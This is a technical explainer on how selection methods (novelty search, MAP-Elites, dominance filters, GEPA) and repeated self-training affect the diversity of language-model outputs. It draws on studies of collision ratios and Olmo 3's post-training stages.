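Novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average to solve the medium maze, while the goal-based search needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, selecting by closeness to the goal did no better than selecting at random.

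NEAT includes a form of fitness sharing, which protects networks with unusual structures. The goal-based search still did poorly, presumably because networks with very different wiring can all end up in the same dead end.

Another of Lehman and Stanley's tests is closer to the problem with dominance filters. They defined a robot's behaviour as its score, so novelty search rewarded unusual distances from the goal instead of unusual positions. It then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, and this version treated them as identical. Crowding distance has the same limitation because it also uses only scores. More scores would help, because a robot's distances from several landmarks would determine its position. Similarly, scores on many sufficiently different criteria can come close to describing what a candidate does.

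### When novelty alone fails

Novelty search depends on limits to what a candidate can do. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could wander into empty space and always end somewhere new. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and the goal-based search in 2 of 100, not a significant difference.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, report more generally that novelty search does poorly in very large behaviour spaces. But adding measurements doesn't necessarily hurt it. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot's path by 200 positions instead of one, novelty search still solved the walled maze consistently. It did poorly when behaviours could keep differing in ways that had nothing to do with the task.

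A filter that selected only for novelty would fill the training set with nonsense, because there are countless strings of random words and each is unlike every sensible response. Lehman and Stanley suggest rewarding novelty only among candidates that meet some minimum standard. A data filter could do this by setting a quality threshold and choosing a varied set from the responses above it.

### MAP-Elites

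MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune describe, still selects for quality but makes candidates compete only with similar ones. The user chooses a performance score and one or more features, such as a robot's height and weight. The algorithm divides each feature's range into intervals to form a grid of cells, and keeps only the best candidate found so far in each cell, called the cell's elite.

The search starts with random candidates. The algorithm then repeatedly picks an elite at random, makes an altered copy, and measures the copy's performance and features. It stores the copy in the cell that matches those features if the cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the current elite. A fast, heavy robot never displaces a slower, light one because they belong to different cells.

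Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with two versions of NSGA-II on the design of simulated soft robots. One version selected only for speed, and the other also selected for variety, measured as a robot's average distance from the others in bone content and body size. MAP-Elites filled far more of the grid than either version, but its fastest robot wasn't significantly faster than theirs. In the cells it filled, its robots were also further from the best known for each cell than the NSGA-II robots were in the cells they filled. Mouret and Clune call these results preliminary, and only five to eight of the ten planned runs per method had finished.

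They also explain why making variety a criterion can fail. A global competition can discard the best candidate of a common and only moderately good kind, because it wins on neither performance nor rarity. MAP-Elites keeps that candidate because it is the best in its cell.

### The eight responses with style as the axis

If we apply MAP-Elites to the eight responses from the earlier example, with style as the only feature and the sum of the two scores as performance, there are three cells. C and D tie for the highest score in the formal cell at 13, E has the highest score in the plain cell at 12, and F and H tie in the dialect cell at 11. When responses tie, MAP-Elites keeps the one that arrived first.

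A cell can also hold a Pareto front instead of a single elite. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) describes such an algorithm, in which a new solution replaces only those it dominates within its own cell. Of the eight responses, this rule would remove only G, because E is also plain and beats G on both criteria.

The table compares these rules with the ordinary front filter and with one that adds rarity as a third criterion. A response's rarity is the share of the pool written in other styles, which is 1/2 for formal responses and 3/4 for the rest.

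| Rule | Survivors | Effective number of styles | Average sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front filter | A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 12.25 |
| Front filter with rarity added | A, B, C, D, E, H | 2.00 | 12.00 |
| Best response in each style | C or D, E, F or H | 3.00 | 12.00 |
| Separate front for each style | All but G | 2.33 | 11.86 |
| No filter | All eight | 2.67 | 11.63 |

Adding rarity stops formal responses from eliminating the others, but plain and dialect responses still compete with each other. E therefore eliminates F, a dialect response that survives when each style has its own front.

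Keeping only the best response in each style makes the styles more evenly represented than in the original pool. This could be a problem for fine-tuning, because the model learns how often each style appears. If a dataset had three styles and 1% of its responses were in dialect, keeping one response per style would raise the share in dialect to a third.

Separate fronts have a similar effect. Suppose a dataset of 160,000 examples is scored on two independent criteria, and 1% of the examples share a rare style. By the formula for the expected size of a front, about 8 of that style's 1,600 examples would be on their front, and about 13 of the other 158,400 would be on theirs. The rare style's share of the data would rise from 1% to nearly 40%. Developers who wanted to keep the original proportions would have to set a quota for each style.

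### Choosing the axes

MAP-Elites preserves variety only in the features its user thought to include. Suppose the eight responses are sorted by whether they score higher on helpfulness, higher on harmlessness, or the same on both. The elites are then C, D and E, and dialect disappears even though every cell is full. The cells are also fixed in advance, and Mouret and Clune point out that the algorithm therefore can't add a kind of candidate its user didn't foresee.

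Solutions that vary along the chosen axes may still be alike in other ways. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that elites with widely different behaviours are likely to have similar underlying designs, because high-performing solutions have much in common. Similarly, a training set with a good response in every dialect might use the same opening, structure and closing advice in every response.

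### A robot with 13,000 gaits

The best-known evidence that a varied repertoire makes a system robust comes from Cully, Clune and colleagues' *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014; published in *Nature* in 2015). They gave a six-legged robot a stored collection of gaits and then damaged the robot.

MAP-Elites built the collection in simulation, using an intact robot. The features were the share of time each of the six legs spent on the ground. Each feature had five possible values, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Performance was the distance the robot walked in five seconds. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, the grid held roughly 13,000 gaits.

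When damage slows the robot down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed in its collection and measures how fast it moves. It then revises its predictions for similar gaits. If a gait is predicted to reach 0.30 metres per second but reaches only 0.10, the prediction for a gait with a similarity of 0.5 falls by about 0.10 metres per second. The robot stops searching once it has found a gait at least 90% as fast as the best remaining prediction.

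Cully and colleagues tested four kinds of damage, including an unpowered leg and two missing legs. The robot recovered in a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. Its median speeds afterwards were 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard hand-designed gait under the same damage.

They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered, using a simulated robot with one leg missing. In the table, Bayesian optimisation means using a statistical model of earlier trials to choose the next one.

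| Method | Speed after 17 trials (m/s) | Speed after 150 trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random picks from the collection | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian optimisation over the collection, without its speed predictions | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Bayesian optimisation without the collection | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Even random picks from the collection did far better than a sophisticated search without it. But the collection differs from the raw search space in that its gaits are varied, they are all fast on an intact robot, and there are only 13,000 of them. None of the tests isolated the effect of variety, which would require a comparison with 13,000 gaits that were just as fast before the damage but similar to each other.

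The choice of features did not matter much. Cully and colleagues tried other descriptions of a gait, such as the energy each leg used, and sets of six measurements drawn at random from a list of 63. After 17 trials, the median speed with random sets was only 4% lower than with the original features. But all 63 measurements described how the robot moved, so even a random set was likely to be relevant to walking.

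A robot arm with broken joints used this approach to drop a ball into a bin. It succeeded every time in 12 of 14 damage conditions, but only 60% and 80% of the time in the other two, where the movements that would have worked were not in the stored collection. In a follow-up, *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) found that a damaged robot with hundreds of stored behaviours could recover, without human help, most of its ability to walk among obstacles.

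The robot benefits from variety because it can try several gaits and measure which one works. A language model can benefit in a similar way if it samples many answers to a problem and a program checks them, but not if it gives a single unchecked answer. The robot also chooses from a stored collection of gaits, whereas a fine-tuned model has only what it learned in training. SPARQ is a closer parallel because it applies methods like MAP-Elites to training data.

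### Treating each task as a criterion: GEPA

Selection by dominance can itself preserve useful variety if the criteria are numerous and different enough. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to improve a language model's prompts without changing the model's parameters. The algorithm repeatedly picks a prompt from a pool and runs it on a few training tasks. A language model then reads the results and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on those tasks, it joins the pool, and the algorithm scores it on separate validation tasks.

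GEPA treats each validation task as a criterion. To choose the next prompt to rewrite, it lists the prompts that have the best score on at least one task and removes any that another listed prompt dominates. It then draws one at random, with a probability proportional to the number of tasks on which that prompt is best. Three invented prompts show how this works:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
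|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.40 |

An algorithm that always rewrites the prompt with the best average would choose P, and one that keeps the top two would choose P or Q, which have similar strengths. GEPA chooses P two thirds of the time and R one third of the time. It never chooses Q because Q isn't the best at anything, even though no prompt dominates it. GEPA's rule is thus stricter than an ordinary front filter and more likely to discard all-rounders. Among the eight responses, it would keep only A, the most helpful, and D, the most harmless.

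Agrawal and colleagues compared three selection rules on four benchmarks, using Qwen3 8B and keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. HotpotQA has questions that require several documents, IFBench tests instruction-following, HoVer tests fact-checking, and PUPA tests whether a system protects private information when it delegates work.

| Prompt to rewrite | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
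|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original prompt) | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 |
| Best average | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 |
| One of the top four averages | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 |
| Best on some task (GEPA) | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 61.28 |

GEPA gained 12.4 points over the original prompt, about twice as much as either alternative. Keeping four prompts with high average scores was no better than keeping one, so the advantage seems to come from keeping prompts with different strengths. Agrawal and colleagues found that an algorithm that always rewrote the best prompt tended to get stuck, much like a search in the maze's dead ends. After one early improvement, it spent the rest of its budget trying to refine the same prompt.

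Unlike a data filter, GEPA keeps the candidates it passes over. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which builds on the method, notes that the pruning affects only which prompt is rewritten next. At the end, GEPA returns the single prompt with the best average score, so the variety helps the search but isn't part of the result. The ablation doesn't measure how much the model's answers vary.

The validation tasks also limit which strengths GEPA can protect. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) notes that the method assumes improvements on these tasks carry over to unseen ones. If none of the tasks involves dialect, a prompt that handles dialect unusually well gets no credit for it. *optimize_anything* (2026) extends the method from tasks to any set of metrics, and *Generative Adversarial Loops* (2026) gives an example with two metrics, both chosen by the people who set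 up the search.

### When dominance preserves variety

Whether dominance increases or reduces variety depends on the selection method it is compared with and the criteria it uses. GEPA compared it with selecting by average score, which favours prompts with similar strengths. With hundreds of tasks as criteria, a specialist prompt has many chances to be the best at one of them. In the eight-response example, neither of the two criteria rewards a dialect response for its style, and the scalar filter happens to keep a plain response that the front filter discards.

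Changing one criterion can reverse that result. Suppose developers replace harmlessness with a score for how natural a response sounds to speakers of the dialect, and that F and H, the two responses in dialect, score 3 while the others score 2. The front then consists of A, the most helpful response, and F, which is more helpful than H. A scalar filter that weights the criteria equally and keeps two responses selects A and B, which are both formal. Of the three styles in the unfiltered pool, the front filter now keeps two and the scalar filter keeps one.

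## How much of the data's diversity passes to the model, in one round and in many

Skobelev and colleagues found that SFT gives a model roughly the diversity of its training data when there are enough examples. With too few, the model can be more or less diverse than the data. Filtering that makes the data less diverse therefore tends to make the model less diverse too. This effect compounds when developers repeatedly train a model on its own filtered outputs, though a dominance filter can preserve more variety there than selecting outputs by a single reward.

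### Why a tuned model can be too varied or too repetitive

Let p be the distribution that the fine-tuning data come from, q the distribution of the tuned model's responses, and C(p) and C(q) their collision probabilities. If the collision ratio R = C(q)/C(p) is 2, the model has half as many effective responses as the data.

The ratio differs between training runs, because each run sees a different sample of data and starts from different random numbers. Skobelev and colleagues show that its average over runs is

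E[R] = 1 + (V + ‖b‖² + 2p·b) / C(p).

V is the variance of each response's probability from run to run, summed over all responses. The bias b is the model's average distribution minus p, and ‖b‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The alignment term, 2p·b = 2Σ pᵢbᵢ, shows whether the bias favours responses that are common in the data. V and ‖b‖² are never negative, so they can only push toward mode collapse. The alignment term is negative when the model gives common responses too little probability, and it can then outweigh the other two.

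Half of the eight responses in the earlier pool are formal, and C(p) for style is 0.375. The table shows three ways a model could fit this pool.

| Tuned models | V | ‖b‖² | 2p·b | Average C(q) | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the runs give 60% formal, half give 40% | 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 0.390 | 1.04 |
| Every run gives each style a third | 0 | 0.042 | −0.083 | 0.333 | 0.89 |
| Every run gives only formal responses | 0 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 2.67 |

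The models in the top row have the right proportions on average, but their outputs still repeat slightly too often, and small datasets make this worse. If a model copied the style frequencies in n randomly drawn examples, V would be (1 − C(p))/n. For this pool, R would average 1.02 with 100 examples, 1.17 with ten and 2.67 with one.

Skobelev and colleagues measured all three terms on two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 100 small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, at each of 100 dataset sizes. For one language, the models started from random parameters, and their output was too varied with the smallest datasets and too repetitive over most of the range. For the other, the models started with a strong preference for 32 common tokens. With 500 training sequences, the collision ratio of these models averaged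 about 4.5. Variance alone added 3.9 to the ratio, more than its total excess over 1 of 3.5, because the alignment term was negative.

### Why more data brings the two together

The limit that Skobelev and colleagues prove on the gap between the two collision probabilities is

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), is zero when the model's distribution q matches the data's distribution p exactly. It equals the model's expected SFT loss minus the lowest loss any model could achieve, so bringing the loss close enough to that minimum also brings the model's diversity close to the data's. For example, if the divergence is 0.01, the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. The same limit holds when C measures the expected similarity of two responses on a scale from 0 to 1.

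The limit is of little use for long responses, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token comes to 5 over a response of 500 tokens. The limit is then 2.2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Evidence about long responses therefore has to come from experiments.

### Survey answers and computer programs

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person's age, education and other characteristics, then asked a survey question with lettered options. The target was the distribution of answers from real respondents in that demographic group.

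Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on every survey, so their answers were far too uniform. The fourth, Qwen3.5 2B, started between 0.99 and 1.10. The table shows the results for the General Social Survey.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest at any dataset size | With all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
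| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

Qwen3.5 2B lost more than half its effective diversity when it trained on too few examples, but recovered it when it trained on more. Above about 3,000 examples, the median ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys.

A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the model's answers match the group's. If 70% of a group favours a policy and the model gives that answer 30% of the time, their collision probabilities are the same. Skobelev and colleagues therefore measured the share of the model's probability that would have to move to match the human answers. The median share fell from 32–76% before fine-tuning to 6–11% after fine-tuning on all the data. The median collision ratios were also close to 1 (1.03 to 1.08) for respondents whose answers weren't used in training or validation.

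The third experiment used CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Whole programs are almost never identical, so Skobelev and colleagues converted each one to a tree of its parts and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. The two Qwen models started too varied and the two Gemma models too repetitive, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. On the same problems, the ratios ended between 0.92 and 1.00. The comparison leaves out programs with invalid syntax, which matters most for Qwen3.5 4B, since only 13.5% of its programs were valid at the start.

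### What this means for filtered data

The CodeNet experiment also tests filtering indirectly, because the models trained only on programs that had passed the contest's checks. The models' diversity moved toward that of the accepted programs. Skobelev and colleagues did not also train models on the rejected programs, so the experiment doesn't show how much variety the filter removed.

The front filter leaves only one style in the eight-response pool, so the collision probability for style is 1. Under the bound, a model with a KL divergence of 0.01 from these data must have a collision probability of at least 0.9, which means at most 1.11 effective styles. The better the model fits the filtered data, the less often it can use any other style on prompts like those it trained on.

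A filter that keeps very few examples also adds variance. ParetoHqD uses 100 examples per model, far fewer than the 3,000 at which diversity settled in the surveys. That threshold may not apply to free text, but the Qwen3.5 2B results show that a small dataset can make a model's answers more uniform even when the data are varied.

A filter that keeps one answer per prompt, as RAFT does, also removes any information about how varied the answers to that prompt should be. A model can partly make up for this by learning from related prompts. In the General Social Survey, 3,000 examples could cover at most a sixth of the 18,270 combinations of question and group that Skobelev and colleagues evaluated, yet the median ratio was already close to 1. But survey questions have a few fixed options, and similar groups tend to answer similarly. A model can learn much less about variation from single answers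 to unrelated questions, such as one about grief and one about tax.

Keeping several answers per prompt is a simple remedy. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a model that writes programs for graphics processors. To preserve variety for the reinforcement learning that follows, its developers keep every correct solution to a prompt, not just the fastest, and draw from these at random in each pass through the data. A front filter could do the same with all the responses on each prompt's front.

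### When a model trains on its own filtered outputs

Image generators often show several pictures for one request and let the user pick a favourite. If the favourites end up in public datasets, the next generation of models trains on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this loop. In each round, the model produces K candidates and a user picks one, with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward. The next model then trains on the picks. If K is large and the model fits the picks perfectly, the probability of an output x changes from round t to round t + 1 by

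pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / Zₜ,

where Zₜ is the average of exp(r) over the model's current outputs and keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

After t rounds, each output's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(t·r), where r is its reward. RLHF with a penalty of β = 1/t would produce the same distribution, so ten rounds of selecting preferred outputs have the same effect as RLHF at β = 0.1. This happens even though training never uses the reward directly and never includes the rejected candidates.

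Suppose three styles are equally common at first and have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5.

| Round | X (reward 1.0) | Y (reward 0.9) | Z (reward 0.5) | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.00 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 36.0% | 24.2% | 2.88 |
| 5 | 59.2% | 35.9% | 4.9% | 2.07 |
| 10 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 1.66 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.7% | almost 0% | 1.01 |

One round reduces diversity only slightly, but ten rounds nearly eliminate Z, and fifty nearly eliminate Y, whose reward is only 0.1 lower than X's. Ferbach and colleagues prove that eventually only the outputs with the highest reward remain. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. In practice, each round uses a limited sample, so chance would gradually eliminate some of these too.

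Choosing among fewer candidates slows the process. With K candidates, an output's probability can grow at most K-fold in a round. With two candidates instead of many, X would reach 36.6% after the first round instead of 39.8%.

### An ideal dominance filter in the same loop

Now suppose each reward is the average of two criteria. X scores 1.4 and 0.6, Y scores 0.5 and 1.3, and Z scores 0.5 on both. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, but both dominate Z. If every response in a style has exactly these scores, a dominance filter removes Z in the first round, leaves X and Y at 50% each, and changes nothing in later rounds.

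The dominance filter removes more diversity than picking by reward in the first round, but less in the long run. After one round, the filter leaves two effective styles, while the reward-based loop still has 2.88. The reward-based loop falls to 1.96 by the sixth round and continues toward one. If Z scored −0.4 and 1.4 instead, its average would still be 0.5, but no style would dominate it, and the filter would keep all three styles in equal shares.

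Real styles don't have identical scores for every response, so a real filter would be less stable. If it kept 60% of the responses in style X and 50% of those in style Y, X would gain on Y by a factor of 1.2 each round. Starting from equal shares, X would make up 86% of the two after ten rounds. A dominance filter preserves the balance between styles over many rounds only if it discards similar shares of each. ParetoHqD's second stage trains on filtered outputs only once, so such differences have little time to build up. Elitism in evolutionary algorithms doesn't prevent this drift, since it preserves the best candidates and not the proportions of different kinds.

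### Fresh data

Adding data from outside the loop in every round keeps the styles in those data from disappearing. If a fraction η of the training data is picked outputs and the rest comes from a fixed reference distribution p_ref, each output x has a probability of at least (1 − η)p_ref(x). With 10% outside data, a style that makes up a third of the outside data cannot fall below 3.3%.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, derive the distribution that such a loop settles into when K is large and preferences stay fixed. In their formula, with the reward scaled as above,

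p(x) = (1 − η) · p_ref(x) · Z / (Z − η·exp(r(x))),

where Z is again the average of exp(r) over the model's outputs. The table applies this to the three styles.

| Fresh data in each round | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| 50% | 39% | 35% | 26% |

Even 10% fresh data keeps the least popular style, Z, from disappearing, although it does not restore the original balance. The fresh data need to bypass the dominance filter, because they can't bring Z back if the filter has already removed it from them.

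In experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 images in each round and kept 2,500. When they rewarded resemblance to an airplane, the model was producing almost only airplanes within ten rounds. They also tried rewarding a classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The class proportions still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

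Wei and colleagues added the possibility that users come to like what the model shows them. In their tests, users' preferences moved slightly toward the model's average output after each round. The model produced more than 95% airplanes by round 20 when the initial preference was for airplanes, and moved toward cats when it was for cats. When 90% of the data was real, the classes stayed close to equal from either starting point.

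The choice of real data can matter as much as the amount. Wei and colleagues aimed to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more each in a test where users initially preferred airplanes. With 50% real data, split equally among all classes, these four ended at 5.9% to 7.7%. With 33% real data, in a mix of classes chosen for the goal, they stayed at 8.4% to 11.3%. Images of the protected classes cost more, so this mix cost about 7% more in total than the equal one. For a dominance filter, this suggests adding unfiltered examples of the styles it tends to remove, instead of a general sample.

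In similar experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a small amount of real data could not offset deliberately misleading selections.

### Using several rewards without adding them up

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that several rewards can preserve variety even without fresh data. Before each pick, their method chooses one reward at random, using r₁ with probability q and r₂ with probability 1 − q. The update for many candidates becomes

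pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [q·exp(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − q)·exp(r₂(x))/Z₂],

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂) over the model's current outputs. As one style becomes common, it raises the average on the criterion it excels at, which reduces its further gains there. The other style then gains relatively more from the other criterion. With q = 1/2, the three styles with two scores each develop as follows:

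| Selection rule | X, Y, Z after 10 rounds | X, Y, Z in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two criteria | 73%, 27%, 0.5% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| One criterion chosen at random for each pick | 62%, 38%, 0.2% | 65%, 35%, 0% |
| Ideal dominance filter | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |

Both rules that keep the criteria separate preserve X and Y but lose Z. Falahati and colleagues prove that the shares approach q and 1 − q when the styles each reward favours score very badly on the other reward. Here the scores are closer together, so X ends up with more than half.

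Their tests on CIFAR-10 support the idea when the rewards have equal influence. They measured entropy over the ten classes, which is 0 if all images belong to the same class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. After 25 rounds, entropy was 0.03 with one reward, 1.10 with two and 1.69 with five.

The method did poorly when one reward had much less influence. When one of two rewards was used for 30% of the picks, entropy was only 0.04. A stable mixture of 30% and 70% would have an entropy of 0.61, so the less influential preference had almost no effect on the final outputs. The theory's guarantee depends on widely separated rewards and near-perfect training, and these conditions may not have held. A minority preference could therefore disappear even when the selection rule regularly uses it to make picks.

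*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which developers filter a model's outputs and the public then selects from what remains. If some outputs are favourites of both groups, the model eventually produces only those. For example, if developers like X and Y best and the public likes Y and Z best, only Y survives. A dominance filter that used the two groups' ratings as criteria would keep only Y after one round, because Y ties with each of the others on one rating and beats it on the other. So even an ideal dominance filter preserves variety only when no single kind of response is among everyone's favourites.

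### Tests on language models

In their 2026 study of several rewards, Falahati and colleagues also ran a test closer to alignment practice, with 30 rounds of SFT on Qwen2.5 1.5B. In each round, they selected from 500 responses by helpfulness, by safety, or by one of the two at random. Distinct-2, the measure of varied wording, ended near 0.60 with both rewards and between 0.47 and 0.49 with either one alone. Using both rewards also kept the helpfulness and safety scores competitive, whereas using only one lowered the score for the other. The test did not include a weighted sum or a dominance filter, so it shows the value of using two criteria but not the best way to combine them.

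*DIVE* (2025) tested a more direct remedy, selecting for diversity in each round of self-improvement. The outputs were more varied than those from the ordinary loop on all six measures, and the difference grew with each round.

*No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) shows that the filter's criterion can determine whether a model trained repeatedly on its own output preserves variety. Mitchell fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own long-form writing for six rounds. In each round, the model wrote 80 documents and was trained on 40 of them. One filter selected documents whose phrases seldom repeated earlier ones, and another selected those in which the model's next-word predictions had been most uncertain.

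| Selection of 40 documents | Different three-word sequences | Vocabulary | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Most uncertain | +7% | +4% | −3% |
| Least repetitive phrasing | +42% | +30% | −19% |

The small changes from the uncertainty filter were not statistically significant. Text became more repetitive even when Mitchell selected documents at random, so retraining on model outputs can reduce variety without any preference filter. The results concern repetition within each document, and an embedding-based comparison found no difference between the three sets, so they don't show whether separate answers to the same prompt became more alike.

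The uncertainty filter failed because its scores became too similar to separate one document from another. Their standard deviation fell from 2.17 to 0.13 after one round, so the filter chose almost at random. A dominance filter could have the same problem if fine-tuning made the reward scores of a model's responses too similar. It would still find a Pareto front, since dominance counts even tiny differences in score, but noise in the reward models could then determine which responses were on it.

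## Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity in post-training

After ordinary post-training, Olmo 3 kept only about a third of its original output diversity. Karouzos and colleagues could trace the loss because Olmo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and a saved copy of the model from every stage. Two versions of the model went through the same three kinds of training on different data, and each lost most of its diversity at a different stage. The study is the most detailed evidence on how narrow fine-tuning data affect a real model, although the researchers did not test a dominance filter.

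### Three ways to train one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. One is the base model, which has had no post-training. The others belong to three lineages:

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (3 checkpoints) | 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning, from two teacher models | 200,000 pairs | 105,000 prompts with checkable answers |
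| Instruct (3 checkpoints) | 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from more sources, starting from Think's SFT checkpoint | 260,000 pairs, some of them from longer conversations or judged by a GPT model | As for Think |
| RL-Zero (6 checkpoints) | None | None | Rewards for maths, code, instruction-following or a general mix |

Think had two teachers. The developers' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes using QwQ-32B for most of the maths, code and precise instruction-following prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 for chat and safety. Most kinds of prompt therefore had only one teacher.

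Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers from each checkpoint for every prompt in 15 tasks, including maths, code, summaries and stories. They removed Think's reasoning before comparing the final answers. They measured diversity with EAD, mean pairwise embedding distance, the Vendi score, and a classifier's estimate of how far the answers contradict one another. Their stage-by-stage figures use embedding distance, which Su and colleagues advise against, but the Vendi score also fell sharply.

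### How much each stage removed

The table gives the average change over the 15 tasks, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

By the Vendi score, the effective number of responses fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 in both finished models.

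The −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model, but Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint. That checkpoint had already fallen to 38%, and Instruct's SFT finished at 62%, so this stage raised diversity by 24 points. Broader data may have taught the model new kinds of answer, or brought back kinds it had learned before post-training and stopped using. In either case, a narrow round of SFT did not do permanent damage.

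DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is because Think had little diversity left after SFT. But DPO removed 37% of the diversity Instruct had after SFT and 11% of Think's, so different starting points don't fully explain the gap. Both models could have been approaching the same lower limit on diversity, but they also trained on different preference pairs.

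The averages combine tasks with very different results. SFT lowered Think's diversity by 45 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and by 80 points on XSum, a set of news articles to summarise. On the maths problems in GSM8K, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points and RL then cut it by 37.

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence for skipping SFT and DPO, because most of these models had improved very little. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The exception is a variant trained longer on code, whose success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from under 2% to 66.5%. Its answers as a whole stayed as varied as the base model's.

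### Better stories that resemble one another

The base model's stories were more varied than its answers to any other task, with 6.9 effective responses out of 16. The two finished models each had only 2.6, but GPT-4.1 mini picked their stories over the base model's 97.3% of the time. RL-Zero's stories stayed as varied as the base model's and were picked only about half the time.

Most of the measured improvement came from SFT, before the narrowing was complete. After SFT alone, Instruct had 51% of the base model's diversity on this task and won 93.1% of comparisons. DPO and RL then reduced its diversity to 37% of the base model's and added about four points to the win rate. These later stages may have improved the stories by more than four points reflect, since a model that wins 93% of comparisons has little room to score higher.

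Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made Think's answers alike. They made the Think checkpoints answer immediately and concluded that this recovered no diversity. Their averages support that conclusion on most tasks, but not on summaries. For the finished model, embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and roughly doubled on summaries of the two sets of news articles. The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may have been mostly mistakes.

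### Wrong answers and right ones

Diversity can fall simply because a model stops making mistakes. Suppose a base model answers a maths problem 16 times, giving the same right answer eight times and eight different wrong answers. If two answers have a distance of 0 when they match and 1 when they don't, the mean pairwise distance is 0.77. A tuned model that gives the right answer all 16 times has a mean distance of 0, although it has lost only wrong answers.

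Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring diversity among all answers and among correct answers only. If diversity falls half as much among correct answers as among all answers, they count half of the loss as real narrowing. The table compares the base model with the finished Think model. MBPP is a set of short programming problems.

| Task | All answers | Right answers only | Share of the fall that remains among right answers |
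|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 95% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.051 | 0.135 → 0.050 | 70% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 65% |

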